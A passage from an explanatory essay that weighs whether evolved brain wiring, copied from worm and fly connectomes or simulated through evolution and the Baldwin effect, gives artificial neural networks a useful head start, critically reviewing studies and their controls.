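Here $x$ is a neuron's activity, $f$ is a learned function of its inputs, and $\tau$ and $A$ are constants. The neuron responds with a time constant of $\tau/(1+\tau f)$, so it responds faster when $f$ is larger. If $\tau$ is one second, the time constant is one second when $f$ is 0 and a fifth of a second when $f$ is 4. The inputs can therefore speed up or slow down the network that receives them.

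The figure of 19 neurons leaves out most of the system. A convolutional network first turns the camera image into 32 numbers, which the worm-like network uses to steer. The result shows that a small, sparse controller can be enough for lane-keeping, which is a simple task once another network has processed the image.

Liu and colleagues based an image classifier on a circuit of 22 neurons that helps the worm learn to avoid the smell of a harmful bacterium. They report that the classifier beat standard models on four image collections. But they built it by rearranging ordinary convolutional and pooling layers to follow the flow of signals in the circuit, so it is hard to tell how much of its performance comes from the worm's circuit and how much from the layers.

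The most impressive results are also the hardest to believe. Liu and colleagues cite 99.99% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for Elegans-AI, a system based on the worm's whole connectome. That score means one mistake in the test's 10,000 small images. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that nearly 6% of the test's labels are wrong, so a system with that score would have to reproduce almost all the labellers' errors. A fault in the evaluation is a more likely explanation than the worm's wiring. A related system did best on 8 of 12 medical image tests, but it relied on several large networks that others had already trained.

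Lechner and his colleagues founded Liquid AI in 2023 to develop the approach. The published design of its 2025 language models consists mostly of short convolutions, with some attention layers. It keeps more of the idea that inputs control how signals flow than of the worm-like neurons. So far, there is little evidence that the worm's circuits help at large scale.

### Whether large models are becoming alike

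If training leads very different networks to the same internal organisation, brains might have reached it too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of an underlying reality.

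To test it, they gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item $i$, they listed its $k$ nearest neighbours inside each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and measured the overlap:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, but the scores were modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with 1,024 items and ten neighbours, and one pair of models scored 0.135. This means that, on average, the two models shared about 1.35 of an item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

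When Koepke and colleagues raised the number of items to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model's closest match is a car seen from the same side, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap is still thousands of times what chance would produce, and it stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. So the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed much better.

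The measurements can also exaggerate convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that wider models score higher on several measures even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to find the score each pair of models would get by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

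In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think scale was not the main difference. They connected all the items in each model into one network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and found that models also increasingly agree on which items are linked. The agreement weakened when they required the distances to match as well. All three studies are compatible with a modest form of the hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which things belong together, though not on exactly how similar they are.

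Some of the similarity arises without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure. Random networks of similar design can pass on similarities already in their inputs, so a high score doesn't prove that two models discovered the same facts about the world.

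### Whether they are becoming like brains

The best controlled evidence for convergence with the brain comes from Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training or type of training image, and used each one's activity to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Across the brain, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. Early layers best matched early visual areas, and later layers best matched areas further forward in the brain.

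Models trained on ordinary photographs did better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells, but all three types of training helped. Size mattered less, as the correlation rose only from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many parameters. In a comparison of existing vision models, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) similarly found that the better performers resembled both one another and the human visual cortex more closely.

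Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The match improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, but the trend reversed among the best models. A small network from 2019 matched the neurons at least as well as a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people did. The most accurate networks also relied more on backgrounds and textures that people ignore.

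These findings don't necessarily conflict. Raugel and colleagues varied one family of models and compared them with brain scans, which blend the activity of many neurons. Linsley and colleagues compared many model designs with the activity of single neurons. A model could capture the broad organisation of human vision and still identify a dog by different features than people use.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Several very different models tied for the best match, so the researchers applied a stricter test. They checked whether a model that matched one brain area also had that area's typical pattern of similarity to all the other areas. This pattern was very stable from person to person, but even the top models often failed to reproduce it. In a contest based on mouse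 vision, described in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026), a small network with more robust behaviour ranked only 13th for its match to mouse neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence anyway. They consider two layered networks that solve the same hard task with as few units as possible. If their final layers match after a simple linear transformation, then their earlier layers must match too, and so must at least a fraction $m/d$ of the individual units in a layer, where $d$ is the number of units in one network's layer and $m$ is the smallest number the task requires. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% of the units must have a counterpart in the other network.

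Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable, but that conclusion depends on their assumptions holding outside the theorem. If the layer has 10,000 units and the task needs only 80, the theorem's guarantee falls below 1%. Large AI models may have far more units than they need, and nobody has shown that brains have only as many as they need.

When a brain and an artificial network converge on the same computation, that is good evidence that the computation is portable. If a network running on silicon and trained by back-propagation learns edge detectors like a cat's, those detectors can't depend on living tissue or on the cat's ancestry. But the same evidence weakens the case for copying, because the network learned them without anyone copying a cat. Copying a structure might still save an engineer time or data, as convolution did when labelled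 images were scarce.

Copying the brain is more useful where machines don't converge with it on their own. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to attend to the parts of an image that people consider important. This made the networks' decisions more like people's and their internal responses more like those of neurons in monkeys. But a network that used different features from people had already beaten them at naming objects, so being unlike a brain isn't necessarily a fault.

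## Whether evolved wiring helps on tasks the animal never faced

The most direct way to test whether evolved wiring helps on new tasks is to copy it into an artificial network and train that network on a task the animal never faced. Researchers can now do this with the wiring of whole brains, because they have connectomes for worms, fly larvae and adult flies. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers compare the copied wiring with different controls.

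### Training a network with a fly's connections

The experimenter creates one artificial unit for each neuron and allows a weight only where the connectome has a connection. Training can change these weights but can't add new ones. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, update the units like this:

$$h_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)h_t+\alpha\tanh(u_t+Wh_t)$$

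Here $h_t$ lists the activity of every unit at step $t$, and $u_t$ is the outside input. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls how quickly new activity replaces old. The matrix $W$ holds the weights and is zero wherever the fly has no connection. The connectome comes from one adult male fruit fly and has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, fewer than one in a thousand of those possible.

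The weights start at random, so the network keeps only the fly's pattern of which neurons connect to which, not how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited its target.

A high score alone wouldn't show that the fly's pattern of connections matters, so the experimenter needs a control network that differs from the fly's only in that pattern.

The crudest control keeps the number of neurons and connections but joins the neurons at random. This removes nearly all of the brain's hubs, which are neurons with far more connections than most. If the fly's wiring did better than this random network, the hubs might be the reason, and an engineer could add hubs without studying a fly. *Degree-preserving rewiring* rules out this explanation by keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but shuffling which neurons they join.

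Suppose a network has four neurons. A and B connect to each other, and so do C and D. To rewire it, we pick the connections from A to B and from C to D, and swap their targets:

$$A\to B,\;\; C\to D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A\to D,\;\; C\to B$$

The connections from B to A and from D to C stay the same. Every neuron still has one incoming and one outgoing connection, but the two pairs have become a single loop, $A\to D\to C\to B\to A$. All four connections used to be reciprocal, meaning that another connection ran the opposite way, and now none is. A signal from A used to reach only B and return after two steps, but now it reaches every neuron and returns after four.

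A program makes many such swaps on a real connectome, rejecting any that would duplicate an existing connection. If the fly's wiring outperforms the rewired version, something about its arrangement helps beyond the number of connections each neuron has, though the comparison doesn't identify what.

### Addition

Cho and colleagues trained their network to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 100. They trained it on 3,584 of the 5,151 possible sums and tested it on 792 that it hadn't seen in either order. They fed the digits into groups of arbitrarily chosen neurons and read the answer from 101 other groups, one for each possible total.

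The fly's wiring averaged 92.77% over four runs, and the rewired controls averaged 67.93% over eight. The fly runs varied a lot with the random starting weights, scoring 99.12%, 97.22%, 95.96% and 78.79%, but even the worst beat the best rewired run, which scored 72.47%. The fly's wiring did no worse on sums that involved carrying a ten than on other sums.

The eight control runs used only three rewired networks, so the fly's wiring would rank first of the four a quarter of the time even if it were just another random arrangement. The size of the gap is stronger evidence. The three rewired networks averaged 68.0%, 66.9% and 68.8%, and another network of the same kind would be very unlikely to average 93%, as the fly's wiring did. The fly's wiring therefore almost certainly has some property that helps with this task and that degree-preserving rewiring removes.

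The rewired networks also learned something about addition, since their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average. Training stopped after at most 100 passes through the examples, so the fly's wiring may have sped up learning without improving the best achievable performance.

This result is close to the evidence that would count against the weaker embodied claim, that evolved computations are narrow. The task was adding two-digit numbers, which flies don't do. The network had no body, and the control matched its number of connections at every neuron.

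### A language with 100 words

In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the network to describe simulated sensations on a fly's six legs. For example, it might receive strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg, and had to prefer a sentence that gave the two events in the correct order. The test used pairs of sensations that had never appeared together in training.

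Each test item had two scenes, the original and the same events in reverse, and two matching descriptions. The network gave a probability to each of the four combinations of scene and description. It passed only if both correct combinations scored higher than both incorrect ones. If the four scores were in random order, the correct ones would take the top two places with probability

$$\frac{2!\times2!}{4!}=\frac{1}{6}\approx16.7\%$$

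Cho and colleagues tried four sets of neurons for feeding words in and reading them out. They trained the fly's wiring once with each set and compared it with four rewired networks. The fly's wiring averaged 61.59% and the rewired networks 44.17%. When the researchers replaced the sensations with those from another scene, the score for the fly's wiring fell from about 61% to 19% on the items they tested, so the network was using the sensations and not just the sentences.

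The fly's wiring did better with all four sets of neurons, but the gap was 26 points with the set the researchers had used to develop their method and 12 to 16 points with the others. The typical advantage may be closer to 14 points than to the average of 17. With the original set, the fly's wiring scored 71.35%, and the 20 rewired networks they tested scored between 37% and 59%. It would rank first of the 21 networks by chance about 5% of the time.

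This task is somewhat familiar to a fly because the sensations enter the network through 2,837 of the neurons that carry touch, taste, movement and pressure from a real fly's legs. The wiring beyond those neurons may already help to tell one leg from another and one sensation from another. Addition is a better test of whether the wiring helps on an unfamiliar task, because its inputs go to arbitrary neurons.

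Cho and colleagues also trained a dense network, in which every unit connects to every other, on the language task. It averaged only 8.72% over four runs. A network can score below 16.7% if it favours one description whatever the scene, because it then fails every item. The dense network had apparently barely learned to use the sensations. It had about as many weights as the fly's network but only 5,058 units, so it had far fewer places to store information. Its failure is poor evidence about what a well-tuned ordinary network could do. Cho and colleagues report no results for a dense network on addition.

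The most important difference between the fly's wiring and the rewired controls is that reciprocal connections make up 29.9% of the connections in the fly and only about 0.5% in the controls. Two neurons that excite each other can pass activity back and forth, which might help a network remember a number or a sensation for a few steps. If this explains the fly's advantage, an engineer could get it by adding reciprocal connections to a random network, without copying the rest of the fly's wiring.

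Easier access to the output neurons is a less likely explanation. The fly's wiring did better even though its shortest route from a leg neuron to an output neuron averaged 2.6 connections, compared with 1.4 in the rewired networks.

### An advantage that disappeared

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily an experimenter can accidentally give the fly's wiring an advantage. Dhiman trained a 45,669-neuron model of the fly's visual system to report the direction of a moving edge. Flies do this all the time, so the study is more useful as a test of controls than of unfamiliar tasks.

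When Dhiman gave a network with the fly's wiring and a randomly wired network the same untrained starting weights, their errors differed by only 0.002, in favour of the random network. The fly's wiring had done much better in an earlier comparison, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, against 0.698 for the random network. But both networks had started that comparison with weights from a model already trained with the fly's wiring, and those weights suited only the network with that wiring.

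The fly's network still had slightly lower activity, which would matter to an animal that has to save energy. This advantage disappeared when Dhiman switched to degree-preserving rewiring. The average error was 0.516 for the fly's wiring and 0.517 for the controls, over five rewired networks and three sets of starting weights.

Training lasted only 5 or 10 steps, however. The correct answer for an edge moving at angle $\theta$ was the pair $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. If the error is the average over the two numbers, as a mean squared error usually is, a network that always answered $(0,0)$ would have an error of

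$$\tfrac12\left(\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta\right)=0.5$$

On that reading, neither network had learned anything useful when training stopped, so a tie between them is unsurprising.

The rewiring was also light, at about 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap changes two connections, so if the program picks them at random, roughly $e^{-0.33}$, or 72%, of the fly's original connections would remain. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left fewer than 1%. Light rewiring doesn't explain why the error advantage had already vanished against the fully random network, but the short training affects that comparison too.

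Dhiman therefore gives a good reason to distrust any comparison in which every network starts with weights tailored to one of them. This objection doesn't apply to Cho and colleagues, who drew random starting weights in the same way for every network. Dhiman's results are much weaker evidence that fly wiring is useless, and he limits his conclusion to early learning on this one task.

### A fly's brain in a simulated fly

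Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the connectome of an adult fly's brain to control a detailed physical simulation of a fly. The network first imitated an ordinary artificial network that could already walk, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far the simulated fly's orientation was from its target, in degrees:

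| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with its synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
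| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The main comparison for the sharp turn, 8.29 for the fly's network against 13.55 for the rewired one, isn't quite fair. The fly's network used the number of synapses in each connection and whether they excite or inhibit, while every connection in the rewired network had the same strength. With equal strengths in both, the figures are 11.00 and 13.55, so about half of the gap came from information that only the fly's network used. The fly's wiring was still better in all four conditions.

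The network with the fly's wiring also beat an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters. Walking doesn't require fly wiring, though, since the demonstrations came from another ordinary network. At most, the fly's wiring made it easier to learn from those demonstrations and the practice that followed.

This success fits the embodied view as well as the primitives view. Flies walk and turn, and the simulated body had a fly's legs and joints. Wiring that evolved to control such a body should help with these tasks even if it were useless for everything else. Jin and colleagues themselves suggest that the connectome is optimised for the constraints of a physical body.

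A close fit between brain and body is less likely to be the whole explanation because the controller compresses all the simulated senses into 32 numbers and sends the same numbers to every sensory neuron. A signal from the left front leg isn't sent specifically to the neurons that serve that leg, so the network can't make full use of any match between particular sensors and circuits. A better test would put the same controller in a body with four legs or wheels. If it still outperformed rewired networks, the advantage would be hard to attribute to the fly's body.

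### When shuffled wiring wins

In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that a shuffled network can also outperform the fly's. They fed pictures through a model of the fly's eye into the connectome of an adult brain, let the activity spread for three steps, and read the answer from the Kenyon cells. Training could weaken a connection or reverse its effect, but couldn't make it stronger than its number of synapses allowed.

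All the networks could tell blue from yellow almost perfectly. Telling circles from stars was harder, because the training shapes appeared in the left half of the view and the test shapes in the right. The fly's wiring scored 64%, against 50% for guessing. A network with the same number of outgoing connections for each neuron, but random targets, scored 70%. This rewired network also did better than the fly's wiring at judging whether a picture had more blue or yellow dots.

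Random rewiring creates many long connections, which would be expensive for an animal. Correig-Fraga and colleagues therefore measured the total cost of each network's wiring:

$$L=\sum_{j,i} d_{ji}\,s_{ji}$$

Here $d_{ji}$ is the distance between the cell bodies of neurons $j$ and $i$, and $s_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from one to the other. They deleted connections from the randomly rewired network until its total wiring cost matched the fly's, and it still outperformed the fly's network. The fly's wiring outperformed only the networks that also matched its mix of short and long connections, and the margins were small.

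By the researchers' own measure, the thinned-out network had the same wiring cost as the fly's and scored higher. Their conclusion that the fly's wiring is efficient for its cost therefore needs another reason to penalise long connections, such as the difficulty of growing them, which they mention. Connections in a computer don't have to be grown, so an engineer with these tasks would choose the random wiring.

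A large difference in computing time may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for addition. Correig-Fraga and colleagues allowed three steps, so long connections helped greatly by carrying signals from the eye to the rest of the brain almost immediately. Cho and colleagues allowed 64 steps for each sum, so long connections probably mattered less and holding on to information may have mattered more. This explanation is plausible but needs testing with the same network and different numbers of steps.

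There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers made only one network of each shuffled type, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between shuffles. The tasks also aren't wholly unfamiliar, because real flies can recognise shapes in different positions and tell larger groups of objects from smaller ones.

### Images and chess with a larva's brain

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, used the much smaller connectome of a fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept the strength of every connection fixed and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out, an approach called *reservoir computing*. The fixed network, or reservoir, turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and training finds a useful way to read that pattern.

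The larva's network recognised 98% of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test and 58% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. A layered network with the same number of trained weights and a fixed random middle scored 97% and 52%. Both tasks are outside the larva's niche, since larvae have never had to identify handwritten digits or the contents of photographs.

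But reservoirs with random connections can also work well, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare the larva's wiring with a rewired version of itself. Their layered network differs from the larva's in too many ways to serve as that control.

Some of their other results suggest that the details of the wiring weren't very important. When they enlarged the network up to five times by adding artificial neurons that followed only the broad statistics of the larva's wiring, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising. With few training images, feeding the pictures into 26 neurons related to breathing worked better than feeding them into 29 related to sight, so the network evidently wasn't relying on the larva's own way of seeing.

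The larva's network, taking its input from another trained network, solved 59% of chess puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. Yu and colleagues report that transformers trained on so few games did far worse. But the first network received a diagram of the board with every potential move drawn as a link, along with labels for legal moves, captures and defended pieces. This input supplied a lot of chess knowledge before the larva's wiring processed anything.

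A larger version solved 91.7% of the puzzles, but only with a conventional search six moves deep, so this score is poor evidence that the larva's wiring helps. To measure what the wiring adds, Yu and colleagues would have to shuffle the larva's connections while keeping the board diagram and the search the same.

### Borrowing the design without the wiring

Engineers can also copy the general organisation of a fly's visual system and leave out the individual connections. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, did this in a network called FlyVision. Flies process increases and decreases in brightness in separate channels, and FlyVision does something similar:

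$$\text{ON}=\max(0,\,x-s),\qquad \text{OFF}=\max(0,\,s-x)$$

Here $x$ is the value of a pixel and $s$ is the average of its surroundings. If $x$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.5, the ON channel carries 0.3 and the OFF channel carries 0. Later stages combine ordinary convolutions with loops and with interactions between groups of units.

On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the best version of FlyVision scored 66.5%. ResNet18, a convolutional network that doesn't use the fly's design, scored 69.25%. FlyVision had about a third as many parameters, but a version of nearly the same size needed about four times as much computation per image. FlyVision scored slightly higher than ResNet18 on chest X-rays (92.8% against 91.6%) and slightly lower on skin diseases.

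This is the largest test of a fly-inspired design discussed here, and it shows that the design can work on a wide range of images. But the good results may not come from imitating the fly, since a small convolutional network with loops that wasn't based on the fly might do equally well. Li and colleagues suggest removing the separate channels, the loops and the other parts one at a time, which would be the right test.

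### Worm and human connectomes

The clearest null result comes from *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* (Pircher, Pircher and colleagues, 2021), which trained a network with the connections of a male *C. elegans* worm to recognise images. The network reached about 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, but it wasn't significantly better than a random comparison network on either digits or pictures of clothing. In the two comparisons, a difference at least as large in the worm network's favour would arise by chance about 36% and 39% of the time.

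The worm's wiring did not outperform the random network, which was a fairly easy baseline because it didn't preserve the worm's hubs. Ten runs of each network may have been too few to detect a small advantage, but a gap as large as the one for addition would have been obvious. Larger random networks did better than the worm's, which suggests that size mattered more than evolved wiring.

Small pieces of the fly's connectome give a more mixed result. According to Cho and colleagues, McAllister and colleagues found in 2026 that such pieces performed about as well as random networks when used as reservoirs. The fly's wiring had an advantage after accounting for the resources its connections require, and it was more robust to the loss of neurons. These properties are useful, but they don't show that the wiring solves unfamiliar problems more accurately.

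Human wiring is available only in much less detail. Pircher and colleagues also built a network from links between human brain regions, and it recognised digits and clothing less accurately than the worm's. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) trained a reservoir to predict chaotic systems, whose behaviour is very sensitive to small changes. Each unit stands for one of 100 regions of the human cortex. An evolutionary search improved the network's settings over 3,000 generations, and the best version forecast well. Because the search also shaped the network, that success can't be credited to human wiring alone.

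Neither human network is a fair counterpart to the fly's, because a map of brain regions, each containing a vast number of neurons, leaves out nearly all the connections between individual cells. If some human circuit were useful for general reasoning, these networks would probably not contain it.

### A stricter control and a larger test

| Study | Wiring | Task | Control | Result | Main weakness |
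|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Adult fly, brain and nerve cord | Addition | Degree-preserving rewiring | 92.8% against 67.9% | Reciprocal connections not matched |
| Cho and colleagues | The same | Describing sensations | Degree-preserving rewiring | 61.6% against 44.2% | Input uses the fly's own leg neurons |
| Dhiman | Fly visual system | Direction of motion | Random and degree-preserving | No clear difference in error after a fair start | 5–10 training steps, light rewiring |
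| Jin and colleagues | Adult fly brain | Walking and turning | Degree-preserving rewiring | Error of 11.0° against 13.6° in a sharp turn, with equal strengths | A fly's task in a fly's body |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Adult fly brain | Circles and stars | Several kinds of shuffling | 64%, against 70% for random targets | One network per control |
| Yu and colleagues | Fly larva brain | Photographs, chess | Ordinary networks | 58% against 52% on photographs | No rewired control |
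| Li and colleagues | Design ideas only | Photographs, medical images | ResNet18 | 66.5% against 69.3% on ImageNet | Fly-derived parts not tested separately |
| Pircher and colleagues | Worm | Digits, clothing | Random network | No significant difference | Could miss a small advantage |

The addition result is the best evidence that evolved wiring can help with an unfamiliar task, and it makes a modest inductive bias plausible. But it comes from one connectome and one task, which even a simple calculator can do perfectly, and the worm's wiring showed no such benefit on images. Cho and colleagues also trained separate networks for addition and language, so although the same wiring suited both tasks, no single network learned both.

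A stricter control should preserve reciprocal connections as well as the number of connections at each neuron. In the four-neuron example, this means swapping both directions together, so that A and D connect to each other and so do C and B. If networks rewired like this matched the fly's score on addition, the useful part of its inherited wiring would be little more than a high proportion of reciprocal connections. If the fly's wiring still scored higher, researchers could also preserve its communities of neurons and its path lengths, until they found a control that matched its score.

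The comparison also needs a second connectome. If selection produced the advantage, another fly's wiring should have it too, and researchers already have connectomes from both a male and a female. They should fix the settings in advance and use varied tasks, including some that flies perform, to see whether the advantage shrinks on unfamiliar ones, as the embodied view predicts.

The amount of training data may matter even more. The fly's network learned addition from only 3,584 examples, and its advantage may fade with more data, as convolution's did in vision. Researchers could test this by training the fly's network and its rewired controls on increasingly many examples of a harder task. If the controls caught up after ten times as many examples, the wiring would be a way to save data, but if they still lagged as the data grew, the wiring would provide something that extra data can't easily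 replace.

Making the network larger is harder because a fly has a limited number of neurons, and its 25.6 million connections are very few compared with the weights in a large language model. Engineers would need a rule for growing a bigger network with the same useful properties, and would then have to compare that network with a well-tuned transformer using the same amount of computing. Yu and colleagues' enlarged larval networks are an early attempt at such a rule. Growing a network from a rule would also test Zador's idea of compact wiring rules more directly than copying one fly's connections does.

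## How much an inherited starting point speeds up learning

A fly's connectome usually comes from an adult, so an engineer who copies it gets what the fly inherited mixed with what it learned. Some researchers instead simulate inheritance by evolving or compressing a network's starting state, then measure how well the network performs before training and how quickly it learns.

A good inherited starting point can make a newborn competent, a fast learner, or both. A starting point that selection shaped for one task may speed up learning on that task but have no effect on learning other tasks, or even slow it down.

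### The Baldwin effect

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even though parents don't pass on what they learn. If a skill helps animals survive, those that learn it quickly leave more offspring, so the genes that make it easy to learn become more common. Later generations still have to learn the skill, but they start closer to it than their ancestors did.

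Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an animal with 20 possible connections in its brain. It benefits only if all 20 are right. Each gene makes one connection present, makes it absent, or leaves it open for the animal to learn. The animal learns by trying random settings for its open connections until it finds the right combination. If $k$ connections are open and the genes have set the rest correctly, its chance of success within $T$ attempts is

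$$1-\left(1-2^{-k}\right)^{T}$$

With 1,000 attempts, an animal with all 20 connections open succeeds about 0.1% of the time. One with 10 open and the rest set correctly succeeds about 62% of the time, and one with only 5 open almost always does. Each correct gene therefore improves the animal's chances until only a few connections are open. Without learning, an animal with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulated populations never found the right circuit.

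An animal that must learn five of its connections does nearly as well as one born with all of them set, so there is little selection pressure to set the last few genetically. Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme example, and they accepted that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would struggle without learning. Downing, in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, called the effect a very plausible but unproven theory in biology.

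The right circuit in that example never changes. If each animal faces a different task, no fixed circuit will suit them all, and selection favours a start that adapts quickly. We can write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta_0}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\big(\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $L_i$ is the error on task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The expression inside the large brackets is the weights after one step of learning, so a starting point is good if the error is low after that step, even if it was high before. Machine learning researchers call this approach meta-learning. MAML, a well-known version from 2017, finds $\theta_0$ by gradient descent.

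In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) used simulated evolution. In one test, each network had to fit a wave of unknown height and timing from ten points. After 20,000 generations, an evolved network produced a wave before it had seen any points, and five small corrections turned that wave into roughly the right one. The network had inherited the assumption that the answer is a wave, which helps a lot with fitting waves but probably little with other tasks.

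Fernando and colleagues also evolved controllers for a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards in some trials and backwards in others. Offspring that inherited the weights their parents had started with could learn either direction within 30 simulated seconds, but those that inherited their parents' learned weights got stuck running backwards. The researchers ran each version only once or twice, but the result makes sense because a parent may have learned the opposite of what its offspring need to do. Inheriting learned weights worked better on another task, in which each target speed was only slightly higher than the last.

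### Evolved networks that learned ten times faster

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used a similar method, which they call evolutionary conditioning, on one task at a time. Their main task was to link things to their attributes. Given "canary" and "can", for example, a network should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The procedure was:

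1. Create 100 networks with small random weights.
2. Train each one for 100 passes through the examples.
3. Score the trained networks and choose parents from the best three.
4. Give each child the weights its parent had *before* training, plus a little random noise.
5. Repeat for 4,000 generations.

The evolved networks learned much faster when Midler and Vazquez trained them fully, even though their error on the task had stayed flat or risen over the generations. A network from the final generation needed 148 passes on average to reach more than 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for a network with no evolutionary history.

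In a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps and untrained networks for about 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Networks trained the ordinary way kept it up for the full 1,000.

Evolving this starting point took 40 million training passes, with 100 networks trained for 100 passes each in each of 4,000 generations. Each network that later learns from it saves 1,449 passes, so it reduces total training only after about 27,600 networks have used it. Animals have to live and learn anyway, so evolution requires no extra trials, but an engineer would have to run them all and would therefore need a starting point that many systems could share.

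eLife published the preprint *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in August 2026 and assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection contributed and wanted a comparison with networks that received training and noise but no selection. The other considered the method a rediscovery of earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues, and suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings, because networks that seemed to learn nothing in 100 passes were nearly perfect after 148.

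The noise alone is a good reason to want a control without selection. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, with no selection at all, this noise would build up to a standard deviation of about

$$0.01\times\sqrt{4000}\approx 0.63$$

That is about 11 times the spread of the original weights. Small networks often learn faster from larger starting weights, because back-propagation sends only weak corrections through very small ones. Larger weights could also explain why the evolved networks separated broad and narrow categories at the same time, while ordinary networks learned the broad ones first. If larger weights are the cause, an engineer could get much of the benefit by choosing larger random weights, without evolving anything.

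Midler and Vazquez measured learning speed only on the task they had selected the networks for, which was linking things to attributes. They didn't test whether the networks would learn anything else faster, so the tenfold speed-up is evidence only about ancestral tasks. A reviewer suggested evolving the networks on a range of tasks, which would be closer to what animals face.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wong, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) tested an inherited starting point on equations that describe physical processes such as the spread of heat. Simulated evolution shaped the early layers, and each network then learned only its last layer. On new equations from the same families, the evolved networks were more than ten times as accurate as networks from a gradient-based method like MAML, and used a fraction of the computation. Some of that speed comes from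 the design, since a single calculation can find the best last layer for the simpler equations. The result shows that an inherited starting point can help with new tasks if they resemble those used during evolution.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Midler and Vazquez's networks inherit every weight, which the genomic bottleneck makes impossible for a large brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, by Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues, adds this limit. Each neuron in a large network gets a label made of 0s and 1s, a stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons, $b_i$ and $b_j$, and calculates the strength of the connection between them:

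$$w_{ij}=g(b_i,b_j)$$

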